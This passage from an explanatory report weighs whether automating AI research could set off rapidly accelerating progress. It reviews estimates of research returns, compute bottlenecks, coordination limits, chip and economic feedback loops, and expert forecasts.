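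The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When measured by the quality of their best solution, regardless of the compute used, the models improved at the same rate throughout, doubling about every 14.6 months. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach a good result.

The saving also includes time. Each run used one chip and did one experiment at a time, so every experiment could build on the last. A company with thousands of chips runs many experiments at once and learns from them only when they finish. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that compute used for sequential experiments is not interchangeable with compute used for parallel ones, so a multiplier of 2.3 may not carry over to a large cluster.

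### Judging results

TasteVal gives the model a problem, a clear measure of success and quick feedback. Research at a company often provides none of these. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

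On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, accepted their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference matters most for automation, because having one model review another can't fix poor judgement if the reviewers share the same preference.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of research judgement, found a similar weakness. When choosing the better of two AI safety proposals, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. The test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will prove useful, but a model that can't reliably predict their choices isn't yet ready to make those choices in their place.

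These results are compatible with TasteVal's. Models choose experiments well when they can measure whether the last one worked, which saves compute, but they are poor at judging whether a result is important or a question is worth asking. Humans still do most of that judging, which limits the total gain. If judging takes a fifth of a researcher's week, agents that did everything else instantly would make that researcher at most five times as productive. A twelvefold gain would require judging to have taken no more than a twelfth of the week, or about three hours. Anthropic's staff may have spent that little time on it, but more likely the poll was too optimistic or people now check results less carefully than they used to.

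## How automated research would affect each driver

If AI systems could do all of AI research as well as good human researchers, including the judgements people still make, better software would create more research labour. An algorithm that needs half the compute would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who would then improve the software again. If each round came faster than the last, the result would be what people in the field call an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. But automation would make only labour abundant. Chips, training runs, factories and time would stay scarce, at least at first, and the outcome depends on how much that scarcity would slow progress.

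### Research labour

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. The paper counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because a model writes about that many on test tasks of up to eight hours. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people, so even the bottom of the range is roughly a thousandfold increase. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models and that none of OpenAI's capacity goes to customers.

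A large number of weak researchers may not be able to replace a good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. However many AI researchers a company runs, the tasks left to people limit the total. If α is the automated share, research effort can't exceed

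(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could do alone, where σ measures how easily one task replaces another. With 80% of tasks automated and no substitution (σ = 0), the limit is 5. At Tadepalli's central value of σ, 0.61, it is 62, because a company can then lean more heavily on the tasks that AI does well.

The automated share of research may rise quickly. Tadepalli used the time people take on METR's 96 test tasks to estimate that each doubling of an AI agent's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. An agent that could do half the work would reach 80% after one more doubling and 92% after two. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every four months. The main weakness of the estimate is that the tasks are short. The longest take a person about 16 hours, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, while research projects can take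 months.

Automated researchers may also improve some algorithms much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary steps. If both steps use the same amount of compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total compute falls by only about half. They expect the largest gains where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in network design, where a proper test may need a large training run. Progress could then come in spurts that end when the step that hasn't improved uses most of the compute.

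### The ceiling that compute sets

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. The formula that Whitfill and Wu use for research effort, with equal weights on labour and compute, reads

effort = (0.5 · K^ρ + 0.5 · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is experimental compute, L is research labour and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Effort then approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ) when K is fixed at 1. For ρ = −0.2, which means σ is about 0.83, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32.

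| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

The value of σ makes little difference if labour grows tenfold, which is roughly the increase Cotra thinks AI has already given Anthropic, but a large difference if it grows a thousandfold, as Chan and colleagues' estimate implies. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the difference between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 as minor until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula already gives a threefold gap at 1,000-fold.

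Forethought assumes that progress speeds up in proportion to effort (λ = 1). At the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, 32 times the effort would speed up progress only about fourfold.

Even with λ = 1, the gain in pace fades. Suppose r is 1, algorithms have been improving threefold a year, and unlimited AI labour arrives overnight, so effort jumps to 32 times its previous level and stays there. Efficiency would then rise 32-fold in about eleven months instead of a little over three years. By then each further improvement would take 32 times as much effort as before, so the pace would be back to threefold a year and still falling.

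Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100. Epoch AI once used a figure for American manufacturing, with σ at about 0.7, to argue that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had risen even tenfold. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that such numbers apply to AI research:

- The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and the forecast stretches them over many factors of ten.
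- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in one survey guessed that making every colleague as good as the best would speed up progress about sixfold.
- Substitution is easier in the long run, because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

The argument about smarter workers seems the strongest, since nobody has observed a factory whose staff became several times as clever. Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because more thought could greatly improve the design of experiments. This adds less than the other arguments, since it is a judgement by the same people who doubt the ceiling. Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

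### When growth runs away

Whitfill and Wu's equation also shows when the software loop would speed up without limit. If a fixed stock of chips runs the AI researchers, their number grows in proportion to software efficiency A, while experimental compute stays constant. Growth then runs away in three cases:

- φ is above 1, so that each idea makes the next one easier to find. The value of σ doesn't matter.
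- φ is exactly 1, and σ is at least 1.
- φ is below 1, and both σ and r are above 1.

Most evidence puts φ below 1, so the last case is the relevant one. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. That means r would have to be above 1.7 with the weight of 0.6 that follows from Greenblatt's guess about compute, or above 3 with the weight of one third implied by AI companies' spending.

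These conditions assume that the compute needed for each experiment stays the same. But an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given ability also halves the compute needed for experiments on models with that ability. If such experiments are informative enough, both inputs grow with software, and r above 1 is sufficient whatever the value of σ. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest model, the ceiling applies again. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

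### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They follow one trip around the loop using elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The acceleration occurs if

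returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, treating each extra point as multiplying capability by e, about 2.7. Capability then responds to algorithmic efficiency with an elasticity of about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They take the returns to research to be 1, so each doubling of efficiency must double research effort to produce the next doubling. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

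One estimate of how much each point actually adds compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear gain at the start of this period and a fourfold gain at the end. That works out to about 9% per point, a little under 60% of what the loop needs.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure, which comes from a survey of Anthropic staff, is very likely too high. It also measures only people's speed. If labour has a weight of 0.55, quadrupling that speed raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or less than 5% per point. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the relevant gain is the one from the newest models. Staff estimated their speed-up at about 12 times in October. If the best internal model was then less than about seven points ahead of the one behind the fourfold figure, the latest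 gains would be above 15% per point, taking the poll at face value.

The threshold also depends heavily on r, because the three elasticities multiply. The table holds the response at 6.5 and uses published estimates of r.

| Source of r | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 19% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 15% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 12% |
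| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 8% |

With the highest estimate of r, the 9% gain would already be enough. The value of 1 may be too high for the present, since it leaves out the fast growth in compute that companies use for coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues could not include this growth because no company publishes the share of its research budget that goes to coding agents.

### Training scale

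Automation has the least effect on the size of training runs. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, as in the extreme model where capability is min(A, T) · T, better algorithms stop helping once training compute stops growing. Chan and colleagues warn that r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, because researchers measured it while compute was growing quickly. The figure of 6.5 above has the same problem because it assumes that better algorithms and more compute raise capability equally.

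Training also takes time. The longest runs last three months or more, so a company that needed one for every generation would get at most four generations a year, however many researchers it had. Developers can instead improve an existing model with further training, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs, but nobody knows the limits of either approach.

Data may become scarcer too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In AI research, agents can make their own data by changing a program, running it and checking whether it got faster. Biology depends on laboratory experiments, so adding AI researchers there would mostly lengthen the queue for the laboratory.

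### Chip design, chip production and money

If AI can also do chip research, the stock of compute is no longer fixed and begins to improve. Forethought estimated the chance that each of three feedback loops would accelerate by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Loop | What AI does | r | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and ways of using models | about 1 | 50% |
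| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of chip and equipment companies | about 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | Controls robots that build factories and chips | above 1 | 80% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts with an r of about 3 for research labour. It doubles this to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, then cuts it to 4 because the easy improvements will run out. A 65% chance seems cautious for an r of 4, but silicon chips may be near their physical limits. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots' design pushes r above 1. Scarce minerals could lower it, though better extraction has made up for such shortages in the past.

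The r values of loops that run together add up. A software loop with an r of 0.7 and a chip technology loop with an r of 0.5 would each fade alone, but together they would have an r of 1.2 and accelerate. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the first two accelerated would be about 83%. The 75% estimate is lower because all the loops fail if extra intelligence turns out not to help research much.

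The odds improve as the loops get slower. A company can use better software the same day, but better chips take years, and robot-built factories take even longer. Ord reviews a 1985 model by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff that describes the most optimistic version of the chip loop. If AI did the work behind Moore's law, and faster chips made the AI think faster, doublings might take two years, then one, then six months, and computing speed would become infinite after four years. But a batch of wafers spends about three months in the factory. If nothing could shorten that, progress would level off at one doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. This estimate leaves out the time needed to develop new manufacturing techniques, which is much longer.

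*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive when the combined effect of these links outweighs the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. A made-up two-sector example shows how the links can matter more than either sector.

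| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the pace of software improvement | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Change in the pace of chip improvement | 0.2% | 0.8% |

For growth to accelerate, a 1% improvement must raise the pace by more than 1%, and each sector alone falls short of this by 0.2. Two sectors accelerate together if the product of their cross-links is larger than the product of their shortfalls. These two do, because 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 is larger than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With more sectors, the equivalent test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table is above 1, which means that a change grows as its effects pass through all the links.

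In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5% of research in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. A singularity is the date at which an equation gives an infinite value, so the model must stop being accurate by then. The result still holds when there are tasks AI can't do, if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough.

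Revenue from better models already pays for more chips, which links the two sectors. Automation strengthens this link if customers pay for the improvements, but it can't make the economy large enough to fund clusters that keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues also note that investors finance most of the companies' spending based on their expectations, so funding could run out while models were still improving. Local opposition is another limit, and they cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

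### Duplicated effort and communication

The parallelization penalty λ accounts for duplicated work but still lets progress become arbitrarily fast as researchers are added. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026) considers unlimited speedups implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test changes in order.

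Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, meaning the tools that let many researchers divide up work, coordinate and combine their results. Examples include an accurate simulator of a factory and the software that runs a team of AI agents. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools. Automation could turn out in three ways:

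- The tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, and the standard models hold.
- The tools improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, and growth still explodes, but later.
- The tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, and automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge, read each other's code and experiment logs, and skip years of training, and they won't leave to found a rival company. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, as almost all the models did in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

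More chips also can't shorten an experiment in which each step depends on the one before. A company could run more experiments side by side, but it would need faster chips, or methods with fewer steps, to finish any one of them sooner. Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This test would separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which are combined in historical data on r.

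Communication between people is harder to speed up. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it called the limit a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, perhaps because few people were submitting more than two a month.

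The cap shows that AI has made papers easier to write but not easier for people to read and check. Automated readers could help by searching for useful results, and those inside a company may not need papers at all. Someone still has to decide which results to trust, and current models are poor at judging research. More output could therefore slow the spread of good ideas between groups by burying them. Automation also doesn't make companies share their secrets, and faster progress gives the leading company more reason to keep them.

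### Adoption lags

Software has the shortest adoption lag, and AI can shorten it further by rewriting old code to fit a new method. Removing a fixed delay gives only a one-time gain, but automation might keep shortening the time between improvements.

Ord studied what happens when that time, which he calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum. Suppose the first trip around the loop takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on. Infinitely many trips would fit into one year, and capability could grow without limit in that year even if each trip added the same small amount. If a trip can never take less than a month, at most twelve fit into any year. Growth may still be very fast, but capability can't become infinite in a finite time.

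Most economic models leave this out because they assume that every small gain feeds back immediately. In Ord's version, growth can speed up for a long time without approaching a singularity, for example from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. He finds it plausible that automation would raise progress from its human pace to a much faster but steady rate, which would last until the technology neared its limits.

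The length of the shortest useful loop therefore matters a great deal. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, improving its main training takes months, and a new generation of chip-making equipment takes decades. Short loops probably run out of improvements first, because they change only a small part of the system. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

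Adoption outside the laboratories may lag much further behind. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. AI could improve rapidly at optimising algorithms without getting much better at work that is harder to measure. The revenue loop would then be weak even if the software loop were strong.

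### The case for rapid acceleration

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could become if AI did all the research and chips were not a limit. They average estimates from three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

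AI research may also be among the easiest jobs to automate. It happens almost entirely on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and the companies automating it know it better than any other kind of work. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace suggests that partial automation is already having an effect. Forethought adds that AI could improve through smaller experiments, better software around the models, model-generated data or other routes, and that only one of these has to avoid being limited by compute.

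Tadepalli's simulations allow for uncertainty in both the share of tasks that AI can do and how efficiently it does them. In 49% of simulations, both improved fast enough for a software-only explosion. He estimates an r of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold, and 3.45 for the share of tasks. Efficiency is therefore more likely than the share of tasks to limit the feedback loop.

### The case against

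Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, the two inputs that automation helps least, so 49% is probably too high as a forecast. He says the figure is not a probability. Forethought, which tries to account for limited compute, gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

The 17-month figure depends on a λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, contrary to the usual assumption that some of them duplicate each other's work. With the same r but the λ of 0.39 estimated for Stockfish, the tenfold speed-up would take more than four and a half years. Software would also have to become over a billion times as efficient, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation, so it might well reach its limits first. Although r determines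 whether progress accelerates, λ has a large effect on how quickly it does so.

Even r may be below 1. The 90% interval includes values below 1 for two of the three fields that Chan and colleagues use, and all three estimates come from a period when compute was growing fast. Agents also tend to run out of easy improvements, as they did in the earlier speedrun tests, although newer models get further.

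Forecasters have disagreed widely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the recent speed-up. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about automation, which could happen without the acceleration.

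Better data on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability would narrow the disagreement most. In Tadepalli's simulations, this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates ended in an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of the rate differ about tenfold, but the companies that run the leading models could measure it directly.
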